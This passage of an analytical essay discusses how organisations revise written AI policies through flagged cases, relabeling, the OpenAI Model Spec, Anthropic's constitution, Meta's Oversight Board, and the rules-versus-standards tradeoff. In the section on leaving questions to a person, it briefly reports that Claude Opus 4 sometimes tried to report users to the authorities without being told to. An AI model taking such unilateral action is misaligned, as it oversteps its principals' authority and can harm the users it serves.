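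A steady trend does appear with far more data. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It used only models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers arrived with higher standards. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024, so people had not changed their minds about which model was better.

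Policy reviewers may drift less than Chatbot Arena's voters, because they apply a written rule rather than their own standards of quality. The voters' drift is still a reason to have the same reviewers judge the old and new texts in the same week, instead of comparing the new text's score with an earlier one. Any shift in the reviewers' standards then affects both texts, although reviewers who have become stricter will still tend to favor the stricter text.

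Chen and colleagues also recommend fixed reference items. They estimated each month's change in harshness from other pairs of models and subtracted it, which reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. The platform could similarly mix 100 old cases into every test and have reviewers label them again without seeing the earlier labels. If reviewers block ten more of them than before under an unchanged provision, their standard has probably become stricter.

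### What to do with old labels

Once a revision takes effect, the platform still has labels that people assigned under the old wording. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes updates, which clarify the guidelines without contradicting them, from modifications, which change or contradict an existing rule. After a modification, the project team has to review the earlier annotations and correct or discard them, which takes time and money.

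The distinction between clarifying a policy and changing it is useful but harder to apply when the old text was ambiguous. The new exclusion for news reports looks like a clarification because it contradicts nothing in the platform's policy, but it may make about half of the existing labels on news clips wrong, since some labelers had been blocking the clips and others allowing them. Policy writers should look at which decisions changed in the test, whether they call the edit a clarification or a change.

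For most labels, a version mark is enough because the revision doesn't change them. A video about baking bread, for example, was allowed before the revision and still is. *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties* (2024), written for a project that marks names in novels, uses one system of three-part version numbers for both the guidelines and the labeled texts. The second number changes when the authors add, delete or edit a rule, and the third when they correct an error or clarify a rule, for example with a new example. *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation* (2021) also asks for a log of the changes. With version numbers and a log, a later user can find out which text a labeler was following.

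Relabeling makes sense where the revision could change the decision. The platform can have the model apply the old and new wording to its archive, then send reviewers the cases where the decisions differ and every case that labelers decided under the stunt provision. If 2% of decisions change, as in the test, an archive of 50,000 labels would have about 1,000 differences. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the rest, because the model may miss cases that the new rule affects.

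If the uploader has deleted a news clip and only the label "violation" remains, nobody can tell whether the clip showed how to copy the stunt. The platform should leave such labels out of its tests and training data, since a classifier trained on labels from both versions of the policy would learn two incompatible rules for news. It may still want to keep the record for appeals, because reviewers can be asked whether a decision was right under the policy in force when it was made.

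## Who may change the text, and how organisations do it

In his 1921 essay "A Ministry of Justice", Benjamin Cardozo, a judge on New York's highest court, complained that judges kept meeting rules that produced bad results, while the legislature, which could change those rules, seldom heard about the problems. He proposed a small permanent body to watch how the law worked in practice and recommend changes. New York created its Law Revision Commission along these lines in 1934.

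On the invented video platform, the labelers and the policy writers may work in the same office, so a difficult case can reach the writers within a day. Deciding who should answer it is harder, because clarifying an ambiguous provision often means making new policy. In the dispute over the news clip, a safety team might allow news reports only if they leave out footage of the climb, while a team that works with broadcasters might allow all of them, and each could honestly call its new wording a clarification. The choice affects broadcasters, climbers and parents, who probably have no say in it.

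Publication matters for the same reason. If the platform adds its exception only to the model's prompt, a broadcaster can't tell which footage to cut or cite the exception in an appeal. Neumann and colleagues foresee further problems in communities that moderate themselves. Moderators may keep a prompt secret to stop users finding ways around it, and may reword a rule only because the model misreads it. The community's rules could then suit the model better than they suit its members.

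### How OpenAI revises its Model Spec

Anyone at OpenAI may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text. The company reports that people can often reach real consensus once they write down a tradeoff precisely enough to make their disagreement concrete.

Updates often follow public reports of confusing passages or strange behavior, or problems that OpenAI's staff find during development and testing, such as ambiguous provisions. Both resemble the flagged cases discussed so far. Changes in the company's other policies can also require an update.

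If training has taught a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI may change either the model's behavior or the text. Changing the text is sometimes right, but it also lets the company weaken a provision because its models keep breaking it. OpenAI argues that publishing the rules constrains this kind of change by making it public.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced that anyone may copy and adapt the text, and that new versions would appear in a public repository, where readers can compare them. OpenAI also released a set of difficult prompts for testing whether models follow the Spec. It planned to add cases from real use that neither the models nor the Spec handled fully, which would bring flagged cases directly to the people who write the Spec. In March 2026 it released Model Spec Evals, another set of test scenarios, partly to check whether models interpret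 the text as its writers intended.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, version dated October 27) has three stated goals: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. Any company would care about the third goal, but it gives OpenAI its own interest in the wording, which is a reason to give people outside the company some say in disputed provisions.

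### Tracing changes back to cases

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, adds a fifth, from October 2026.

| Date | Main changes | Origin given in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Principles for agents that act in the world; a new order of authority between instructions | New agent products and research; public input for some edits |
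| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on signs of delusion and mania; a section on users' ties to other people | A wish to support people's well-being |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Teenagers' need for clearer boundaries and more support |
| August 18, 2026 | Guidance on false premises and on the model's own limits | None for these additions |
| October 29, 2026 | A new structure based on five values; removal of most detailed guidance on style | A separate post explains the reasons |

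The first update is the easiest to trace. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published on August 27, describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave. Their views largely matched the Spec, and OpenAI adopted changes based on some of the disagreements. In release notes sixteen days later, OpenAI credited "several other improvements" in the Spec to this public input. The notes don't list the improvements or match them to particular answers. The input also came from a survey that OpenAI designed, so this example doesn't show what happens to a dispute that arises in ordinary use.

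Real conversations probably had more to do with the October 2025 update. Earlier that year, journalists had reported on chatbots that reinforced users' delusions, and in August the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. On October 3 the company updated one of its models to recognise distress better, with advice from mental health experts. It updated the Spec on October 27, with examples of how to acknowledge a distressed user's feelings without endorsing an ungrounded belief. These events are probably linked, but the release notes do not mention the news reports or the lawsuit, or identify any conversation where the old text had failed to settle how the model should respond.

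OpenAI usually tries to describe behavior up to three months ahead of what its models do, but in this case it changed how a model responded to distress before it published the expanded guidance. Employees may have been working from a draft, so the dates don't prove that the behavior changed first inside the company. Still, a user who wondered in mid-October why the chatbot had changed could not have found the new guidance in the public text.

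A change log that also gave the reason for each edit could close much of this gap with little extra work. Next to the exception for news reports, the video platform could write, "Added after labelers disagreed about footage of a skyscraper climb." A later author would then know what problem the sentence was meant to solve, and could check whether a proposed edit brings it back. Privacy might prevent OpenAI from publishing a user's conversation, but it could publish an invented one that raises the same question.

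### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It replaced the short principles of 2023, including the ones that Luxi He and colleagues rewrote to reduce disagreement. The new document is much longer and consists mostly of explanations of reasons. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, but Anthropic generally prefers cultivating Claude's judgment to giving it strict rules.

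Flagged cases are harder to interpret when a policy asks the model to use judgment. If two models respond differently to a provision that says "never", at least one has probably misread it, or the provision needs work. But if a provision tells the model to weigh a user's autonomy against their welfare, two different answers may both be acceptable, and the policy's writers might not want to remove the difference.

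Anthropic expects to revise the constitution and acknowledges that parts of it may later look badly mistaken. It consulted outside experts and asked earlier Claude models for comments, some of which led to changes. It also wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with the document. The model that reads the policy can therefore comment on its wording, whereas in OpenAI's 2023 loop the model only produced explanations for experts to read. But Anthropic trained the models it consulted, partly on earlier statements of the same values, so their agreement with the text is weak evidence that the text is right.

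Some gaps in the constitution may never lead to an edit. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the whole document most coherent, taking into account the company's explanations and its views on particular cases. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which are supposed to be consistent with the constitution, so a disputed case could produce a new guideline rather than an edit to the constitution. The constitution doesn't set out a procedure for bringing disputed cases to the people who can amend it.

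### From one post to a new guideline at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the best-documented process for using cases to revise a policy's wording. Its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta funds through a trust, reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies and systems. These recommendations aren't binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly.

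One of the first cases concerned a woman's health campaign in Brazil. In October 2020 an Instagram user posted eight photographs showing symptoms of breast cancer, five of them with uncovered nipples. An automated system removed the post for nudity. After the Board chose the case, the company admitted its mistake, restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board went ahead anyway and ruled in January 2021 that the removal had been wrong.

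Facebook's Community Standards, which the company also applied to Instagram, allowed uncovered nipples in posts that raise awareness of breast cancer. Instagram's own shorter guidelines made exceptions for breastfeeding and mastectomy scars but not for awareness campaigns, so a user who read only those guidelines would have concluded that such a post broke the rules. The Oversight Board recommended adding the missing exception and telling users which text prevailed when the two conflicted. The company then reworded Instagram's guidelines to allow uncovered nipples in health-related situations, and gave breast cancer awareness as one example.

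The new wording helped users understand the rule, but it couldn't prevent the same mistake, because the classifier that removed the post did not use the text of the guidelines. The Board therefore also recommended better detection of text in images, such as the words "breast cancer". Meta later reported that over 30 days in early 2023, improvements of this kind sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed automatically.

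By the Board's own count at the end of 2025, Meta had carried out or made progress on about three quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That figure includes unfinished work and mixes proposals to reword a policy with requests for audits, data and better notices to users, so it can't show how often a disputed post leads to new wording. The Board also chooses its cases and typically decides a few dozen a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals, so most users who find a rule unclear never get an answer this way.

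Meta can also change its policies privately, without going through the Board. This is faster than the public process that starts from cases, and Meta decides which to use. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful conduct this way, and the Board later criticised it for acting hastily.

Even so, no AI laboratory appears to publish a comparable record. Outsiders can't tell how many disputed cases reach the teams that write the Model Spec or Claude's constitution, what share of them leads to an edit, or how long an edit takes. They also can't see the cases in which those teams considered new wording and decided against it. Those cases would be useful because a team may leave a provision unchanged either to rely on judgment or because it lacks the time to revise it. Outside work such as the stress test by Zhang and colleagues can find conflicts in a specification, but it can't show what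 the company does about them.

### Letting students write their own rules

The user in Brazil could contest a decision but had no part in drafting the new guideline. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which people write the policies they live under. They tested it with university students who were drafting their courses' rules on generative AI.

Any member of the group can add a case, such as a student who uses AI to brainstorm ideas for a project. The member first records what the current text implies about the case: that it is allowed, disallowed or ambiguous. Separately, each member votes on what should happen, regardless of what the text says. Members see the other votes only after casting their own. The system compares the two answers:

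| Under the current text | Majority vote | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Disallow | Suggests changing the policy to match the vote |
| Ambiguous | Allow or disallow | Suggests clarifying the policy |
| Any of the three | Unsure | Stays silent, because the group needs to discuss the case first |

Keeping the two answers apart helps to distinguish ambiguous wording from a dispute over values. If the video platform's reviewers all want to refuse tips on climbing a crane but can't agree whether such tips "encourage" a stunt, they need clearer wording. If half of them think adults should get the tips, new wording would only hide the fact that one half had won.

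Anyone can edit a policy, but before saving the edit they have to check whether it changes the status of any related case. One draft in the study allowed students to brainstorm with AI as long as the ideas "ultimately come from students themselves". Another student added a case that the draft seemed to forbid but they thought should be allowed. Others also voted to allow it, the system flagged the mismatch, and a participant rewrote the provision. After a few more rounds, the new version won majority support.

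The researchers ran the study in two classes for three days. In each class, they randomly assigned students to PolicyCraft or to a baseline version that let students write, edit and discuss policies but had no tools for cases. At the end, each group voted on its own policies.

| | Class 1, baseline | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, baseline | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
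| Policies proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Share with majority support | 23% | 74% | 37% | 73% |
| Average vote entropy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

A policy had majority support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group, which is a demanding standard. The entropy is the same two-option version used for the Qwen judgments, and a lower number means more agreement.

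The second class's result looks less impressive in counts than in percentages. Its two groups finished with eight and seven well-supported policies, so the percentages differ almost entirely because of the unpopular proposals that the baseline group also wrote. Writing fewer failed proposals may still save a group time. In the first class, students with PolicyCraft produced twice as many well-supported policies as the baseline group. But each class had only one group for each version, so a few persuasive students could account for part of the gap.

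Students in both groups drew on particular cases, giving one as a reason for 58% of their edits and new policies with PolicyCraft and 53% in the baseline groups. But with PolicyCraft, 32% of edits and new policies responded to a case that somebody else had shared, compared with 19% in the baseline groups. Students using PolicyCraft also found it easier to understand why others agreed or disagreed. This suggests that the system helped mainly by letting students see examples that others would have kept private.

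Students from outside the two classes rated the policies without knowing how each group had written them, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between the versions. Some preferred the PolicyCraft rules because they made it easier to look up a particular use of AI, while others found them too long to keep track of. The greater support inside the classes therefore doesn't show that the policies were better for people who hadn't helped to write them. This matters for any policy whose readers change, such as a class policy that next year's students will have to follow without having discussed it.

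The students didn't have the final say either. The instructors, who were also among the researchers, merged overlapping policies and turned them into official course rules, then asked the students for further comments. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't remove differences in power within a community. But the students proposed some rules that a teacher might not have written, including a ban on using AI to grade students' work.

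### Using generated cases to start a discussion

PolicyCraft depends on people thinking of revealing cases. Its AI assistants could suggest cases and wording, but the 32 students with access to them used them only 26 times in total. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) made generated cases central to the process. The system lets members of a Discord server, an online community built around chat channels, write instructions that specify when a bot should respond to messages and what it should do.

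Whenever a member tests an edit, one chain of models searches for ambiguous phrases, such as "inappropriate language", another for wording that is too narrow, and a third for possible harm to the community. Each chain writes a message meant to expose the problem and collects the bot's actual reply. Another model then checks whether the reply illustrates the problem, and a final step selects five cases for the members to consider. Like Lee and Kahng's tool, the system also reruns the saved cases after each edit.

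Members vote on whether each reply is good or bad, and a split vote gives them something concrete to discuss. They must judge at least one case before saving an edit or voting to adopt it. By default, an edit needs three votes in favor to take effect.

To test the cases themselves, the researchers showed 90 people with experience of online communities two sets of five cases for the same instruction. One set came from Botender and the other from a model asked for ordinary relevant test cases. Most participants thought the Botender set revealed more ways to improve the instruction. On average, participants rated its cases 4.1 for exposing possible improvements, compared with 3.5 for the other set, and 3.9 for being likely to divide opinion, compared with 3.2. The study measured how useful the cases seemed, but did not test whether revising the instructions in response improved them.

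In a second study, closer to real use, 31 members of six Discord servers used the system for five days to design their own bots. They made 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and put 69 bot tasks into use. Members said 59% of their edits responded to specific cases and 37% to general issues.

Some of these numbers reflect the study's rules. The researchers paid each participant $100 and required at least one new or edited proposal a day, so the amount of activity is weak evidence of what an unpaid community would do. Botender generated 95% of the saved cases, but members had to vote before they could save an edit, and Botender automatically saved any generated case that a member voted on. The study also had no comparison group working without generated cases.

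The participants' accounts show more clearly how the cases affected decisions. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after its test replies dismissed people's feelings. Another was divided over a task that referred to religion, but adopted it after reading replies that members found appropriate. In both groups, the written instruction alone had left people unsure what they were voting for. On the video platform, policy authors could likewise show stakeholders ten decisions made under a proposed exception before asking whether they support its wording.

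Botender examines each task separately, so its generated cases miss conflicts between tasks, which matter in longer policies. Participants asked for cases that show these conflicts. Botender also didn't always find a dispute to discuss. In the smallest group, three people who ran a server for a band's fans said they mostly agreed already. The researchers note that this may simply be true of the group, or that the system may need to learn more about a community before it can find its members' disagreements.

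It is also unclear how the method would work with many more people. About 5% of the six servers' 594 members took part in writing the instructions. All five members of the smallest server took part, but on the largest, which belonged to a student organisation, six people designed the bot for a community of 429.

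## When to settle a question in the text and when to leave it to a person

Rewriting a disputed provision, testing the new wording and getting it approved takes work, so an organisation has to decide which disputes justify it. The alternative is to leave the wording open and have a person decide each case. Lawmakers face the same choice, and legal scholars call the two options rules and standards. "Do not drive above 55 miles an hour" is a rule, because lawmakers fix its content before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards whether, for example, driving at 70 in the rain was reasonable.

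If an organisation neither settles a question in its written AI policy nor arranges for a person to decide it, the model decides it by default. When the invented video platform leaves the phrase "encourages dangerous stunts" undefined, the model answers the question about the news clip, and about each similar clip, by whatever reading of the phrase it happens to adopt. To leave the question to a person, the platform has to tell the model which cases to escalate and employ somebody to decide them.

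### Arguments for writing the answer into the text

Two broadcasters who upload nearly identical footage of the same climb should get the same answer. They probably will if the text settles the question, whereas two reviewers reading an open provision may disagree, and one reviewer may contradict her own ruling from last month. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and a bad rule produces the same mistake in every similar case. But a repeated mistake is easier to notice than the scattered mistakes of ten reviewers, and one edit can correct it. This advantage matters less when mistakes do lasting harm, because a model can repeat one thousands of times before the policy's writers find it.

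People also need to know in advance what a policy forbids. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, as Dong and colleagues describe it, American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary reader would have to guess at its meaning. A stunt team that spends a month filming a trailer has a similar interest in knowing whether the platform will carry it. Broadcasters and professional performers have good reason to read a platform's policy, and any user who appeals can point to a written rule, although few users read the policy and extra detail may discourage more of them. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas a standard gets its content only after they have acted.

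A model can apply a sentence of policy to a million videos a day, which no staff of reviewers could do, but people need to review only the disputed ones. If one video in 1,000 is disputed and each takes five minutes, a million uploads create about 83 hours of work a day, or ten to eleven full shifts, which a large platform could afford. If one in 50 is disputed, the platform would need more than 200 shifts a day, and the volume becomes a strong reason to settle the question in the text.

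An open text also gives discretion to whoever applies it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how people and models use that discretion. The study used two public collections of paired chatbot answers, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, in which people had marked the answer they preferred. GPT-4o then judged which answer in each pair, if either, better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty".

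The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs. On the rest, either no principle favored an answer or all those that did favored the same one. Even when the principles agreed, the people who labeled Anthropic's collection chose the other answer 28.9% of the time. In the Peking collection, people did so 14.4% of the time when judging overall preference and 20.0% when judging only helpfulness.

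Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The labelers had never received the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its labelers use their own idea of harm. Buyl and colleagues also count a pair as a consensus when only one principle supports an answer and the other 20 favor neither. GPT-4o alone decided what each principle favored, which they acknowledge may build the model's own perspective into the results. The figures therefore show how far people's choices can depart from a plausible set of principles when nobody gives them the text, rather than that the labelers disobeyed anything.

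Their findings about models are more relevant to the choice between text and judgment. Whenever two principles conflicted, the researchers noted which one the preferred answer followed, and they used these results to rank the principles by priority for each group of labelers and each model. They measured the difference between two rankings as the share of pairs of principles that appeared in opposite order. They also trained two reward models, which learn to predict people's choices and then guide a chatbot's training. On Anthropic's collection, these differed from the human ranking on 14.3% and 20.5% of pairs. But Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot model, differed on 69.0% before training with such a reward model and on 71.2% afterwards. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers did not train this way, differed on about 35% and 37%.

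These models are old, and the margins of error are several points. Still, when the text leaves a question open, a developer can't assume that a model will settle it as the labelers would have. Settling it in the text also takes discretion, since an author who writes "news reports are allowed" makes the same choice that a reviewer would otherwise make. But the author makes it once, in a sentence that other people can read and contest.

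Luxi He and colleagues accept that broad wording has legitimate uses in law because it can adapt to circumstances that lawmakers didn't foresee. But they argue that its value depends on safeguards against misreading, such as appeal courts and a duty to follow earlier rulings, and that training models on written principles has no comparable safeguards. They mention a report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct it considered egregiously immoral, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly told it to. A principle that favors answers "less risky for humanity in the long run" could support such behavior, but they concede that a causal link is difficult to establish.

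### Arguments for leaving it to a person

Precise rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. If the platform banned footage of anyone more than ten meters above the ground without a rope, it would block a training video for roofers and allow a dare to hold one's breath at the bottom of a pool. A person who knows the purpose of the ban would get both right. Kaplow answers this objection by separating when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is, two questions that critics of rules often merge. A rule can be detailed, with exceptions for roofers and a clause on breath-holding, and a reviewer in a hurry can apply an open standard by a crude rule of thumb. The objection therefore applies to simple rules. But each exception takes time to write and test, and nobody can write one for a case they haven't imagined.

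With a bright line, people also know exactly how close they may go, and uploaders can exploit an exception for news by calling their stunts "Breaking news". Vague wording can be exploited too. A stunt channel knows more than any reviewer about what happened off camera, so under an open standard of "reasonable precautions" it can describe its safety measures generously. Whether a bright line or an open standard is easier to exploit depends on what the uploader can fake. A rule based on titles is a poor one because uploaders can easily change them, but a rule based on whether the video shows how to get onto the roof is harder to evade.

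Adding provisions to a policy also creates more possible conflicts. A policy with 20 provisions has 190 pairs that might conflict, and one with 40 has 780. Buyl and colleagues reason that adding principles leaves fewer cases uncovered but probably creates more conflicts, while making principles more specific reduces conflicts but may leave more cases uncovered. They didn't test this by varying the principles, though it fits the experience of people who have patched long policies. Legal systems handle conflicts by ranking their sources of law, and an AI policy can also state which provision prevails. That works for conflicts the policy's writers have noticed. For the others, somebody has to weigh the two provisions when a case arises.

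Neither wording nor case-by-case review can remove a dispute about values, and review makes the answer depend on which reviewer is on shift. The better reason to leave such a provision open is that the people entitled to choose haven't chosen yet, and a policy writer shouldn't choose for them and call it clarification.

Vagueness might also help a divided group agree on a policy. Luxi He and colleagues note that drafters may be more willing to pass a law with several possible meanings, because each drafter can expect their preferred meaning to win. Dong and colleagues likewise hypothesized that ambiguous texts would gain broader support by postponing disagreement until somebody had to apply them.

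The researchers measured a text's ambiguity by how simulated readers disagree about what it permits. They tested this measure on four public discussions from Pol.is, a website where participants post short proposals and vote on one another's. One discussion was about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan and three were about climate policy in Austria. The votes in each discussion fell into two camps, and the researchers scored each proposal by the lower of its two approval rates. A proposal with 80% support in one camp and 30% in the other would score 30%. The ambiguity measure had no significant relationship with this score in any of the four discussions.

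Dong and colleagues also used data from a British experiment in which an AI system wrote statements intended to express common ground within groups of four or five people. They looked at groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal under discussion. Fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more agreed slightly or stayed neutral. The share who disagreed changed little, so vagueness seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without winning over opponents.

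The researchers checked their simulated readers against real people only on campus speech policies, and they didn't account for how long a statement was or how extreme its language was. Strangers voting on proposals may also behave differently from a safety team and a legal team that have to sign the same document, and vague wording may still help such teams agree. But these results give little support to a platform that keeps a provision vague in the hope of pleasing everyone.

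### How many cases make a rule worthwhile

Kaplow chooses between rules and standards by comparing the work each requires. A rule takes more work to create because somebody has to work out the answer in advance, but it takes less work to apply because people don't have to work out the answer whenever they act or judge. Drafting happens once, while the work of applying a standard recurs with every case, so detail is worth the effort when similar cases are frequent.

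This can be put as a formula. Let $F$ be the cost of producing the rule, including the experts' time, testing and approval. Let $h$ be the cost of one human decision and $r$ the cost of having a model apply the rule once. Both methods also make mistakes, so let $e_h$ and $e_r$ be the expected cost of errors per case, meaning the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it does. The rule is cheaper over $n$ cases if

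$$F + n\,(r + e_r) < n\,(h + e_h).$$

If the rule saves anything per case, the break-even number is the drafting cost divided by that saving:

$$n^{*} = \frac{F}{(h + e_h) - (r + e_r)}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new rule costs the platform 6,000 to produce. A reviewer's decision costs 15 per case, plus 5 in expected error (for example, a mistake that costs 100 in one case out of 20). Applying the rule costs 1 per case, plus 9 in expected error. The rule saves 20 − 10 = 10 per case, so it pays for itself after 600 cases.

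If the rule's expected error cost is instead 21, each case costs 22 under the rule and 20 with a reviewer. Every additional case then adds a loss of 2 to the 6,000 already spent, so the rule can't recover that sum however many cases it handles. It can do so only if its error cost is below 19, the point at which the rule and the reviewer cost the same per case.

A rule that fails this test may still be useful for part of its range. Say that 70% of the cases are straightforward, with an expected error cost of 3 under the rule, and the other 30% are difficult, with an error cost of 63. The average is 21. If the model applies the rule only to the straightforward cases and escalates the rest, the average cost per case becomes

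$$1 + 0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 20 = 9.1.$$

The saving is then 10.9, and the rule breaks even after about 550 cases. This assumes that the model can recognise a difficult case and that reviewers used to spend as long on straightforward cases as on difficult ones. If they spent less time on the straightforward ones, the saving is smaller.

The platform should also compare the new rule with letting the model apply the old wording on its own. That might cost 1 per case plus 12 in expected error, which is 7 less than a reviewer and only 3 more than the new rule. Compared with this option, the new rule would need 2,000 cases to recover its drafting cost. An author who compares the rule only with human review would overestimate its value.

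The choice depends on how many cases arise before the rule goes out of date. At ten cases a week, the platform needs 60 weeks to reach 600, and the product or the law could change sooner. An average error rate also doesn't show who is harmed. If a reviewer errs in 5% of cases, the errors probably affect many kinds of user, but a rule that errs in 9% may wrongly refuse every member of one small group. The platform could give such errors more weight, though it would have to set that weight by judgment.

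### What changes when drafting is cheap

Language models can write a provision in seconds, which seems to favor rules across the board. The effect is smaller if most of the drafting cost isn't drafting. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 pays for writing the text, and the other 5,000 pays for experts to decide what it should say, test it and get it approved. Free drafting then lowers the break-even number only from 600 cases to 500. To make a large difference, models would have to reduce the cost of the whole process:

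| Rule's expected error cost per case | Saving per case | Cases needed if the rule costs 6,000 | Cases needed if it costs 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 400 | 40 |
| 9 | 10 | 600 | 60 |
| 14 | 5 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 18 | 1 | 6,000 | 600 |
| 21 | −2 | no number suffices | no number suffices |

A tenfold cut in the cost of adding a rule makes rules worthwhile for much rarer situations, but it doesn't justify a rule that leads to serious mistakes. It may even produce more such rules. Authors who can add a provision for every 60 cases will soon have a long policy, with more possible conflicts and more text for a model to misapply. This increases the expected harm from errors under every provision, including the old ones.

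In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) believe that technology will make the choice unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". A person facing a decision would receive the one command, or micro-directive, that fits the situation. It would be as easy to follow as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard, without the drawbacks of either. A speed limit that changes with rain and traffic is a plausible case, because sensors can measure the conditions and the government can state its goal.

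The platform can't state its goal so exactly. "Discourage dangerous stunts without suppressing news" leaves open how much danger to accept for the sake of news, and a machine would have to decide that tradeoff. In the tutoring project, a codebook that GPT-5.6 Sol revised without the experts' decisions was no more accurate than the original. Casey and Niblett could reply that a machine might learn the tradeoff from earlier rulings, and the codebook revised from the experts' labels and reasons suggests that this can work. But people would still have to make rulings, at least on new kinds of cases, so the catalog would depend on the human judgment it was supposed to replace. The public would also find a catalog of a million commands hard to read or debate before it took effect.

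Cheap computation may also favor standards. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that standards have the advantage of evolving as courts apply them to new facts, and that their disadvantage, uncertainty, shrinks as computers get better at predicting how courts will apply them. A stunt team that can run a rough cut of its trailer through the platform's model and see the likely verdict has less need for a written exception. That helps only if the model predicts reviewers' decisions well, and a team that can test unlimited cuts will also learn what the model fails to detect.

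### Predicting which wording will cause disputes

The break-even calculation needs an estimate of future cases, which authors rarely have when they write a provision. In *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (Free Systems, 2026), Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal tested whether a rule's wording helps predict them. They used prediction markets, websites where people trade contracts on future events. Each contract has rules for how the market will decide the outcome, and traders can dispute the decision.

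Unclear rules can be expensive. More than $6 million was at stake in contracts on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, according to a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. "Official information" pointed to Maduro and a "consensus of credible reporting" to the opposition, so how the contracts should pay out depended on which source counted.

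Hall and Paschal collected the rules of 10,000 contracts from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. They had GPT-4.1 score each set of rules from 0 to 3 on ten possible flaws, such as failing to name a source for the result, and trained a statistical model to predict disputes from the scores. Given one contract that ended in a dispute and one that didn't, the model picked the disputed one about three times in four. They also graded the contracts by predicted risk, and those with the worst grade, CCC, were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those graded A. The strongest predictors of a dispute were a vaguely defined question, uncertainty about which person or thing counted, and no named source for the result.

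The result doesn't show that better wording would have prevented the disputes. Hall and Paschal point out that some events may be both hard to judge and hard to write rules for. The grader's training data may also have included famous disputes, and Hall and Paschal plan to repeat the test on contracts whose outcome is still open. Even if the ratio of 3.4 holds, most contracts with a bad grade may never lead to a dispute. If one A contract in 200 led to a dispute, about one CCC contract in 59 would. A platform could reasonably use such scores to choose which provisions to read first, then wait for actual cases before rewriting them.

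An early version of Hall and Paschal's instructions for the grader listed institutions that could count as an official source, including the Federal Reserve, FIFA and the Grammys. GPT-4.1 stuck to the listed names and didn't recognise similar institutions in other fields, so they replaced the list with a general description. They report no figures for this change, but their experience is a reason to be careful with lists of examples in any text that a model applies.

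### A rule for drivers at railway crossings

When a kind of case comes up often, another way to write a rule is to wait until people have decided enough of these cases and then record what they did. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a judge and legal scholar, recommended something similar in *The Common Law* (1881). He argued that a judge who has seen juries deliver verdicts on the same kind of facts for years should be able to state what careful conduct requires without asking another jury. He later had the chance to lay down such a rule himself as a U.S. Supreme Court justice.

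Nathan Goodman was driving a truck towards a railway crossing he knew. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, but a railway building hid the track until he was about 20 feet from the first rail, according to LexPlug's *Baltimore and Ohio R.R. v. Goodman*. That left him roughly two and a half seconds before he reached it. A train killed him, and the representative of his estate sued the railway.

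In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Company v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Holmes wrote the U.S. Supreme Court opinion rejecting a claim against the railroad. He held that a driver who can't otherwise be sure that no train is dangerously near must stop and get out of the vehicle before crossing. He did not leave the question of due care to the jury because he thought the courts should set a clear standard for it.

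The rule lasted seven years in that form. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), a truck driver in a line of traffic tried to cross the tracks on a busy city street in daylight, with an obstructed view. The trial judge ruled for the railway without letting the jury decide, and the appeal court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and limited *Goodman*. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, drivers have no general duty to get out and inspect the track.

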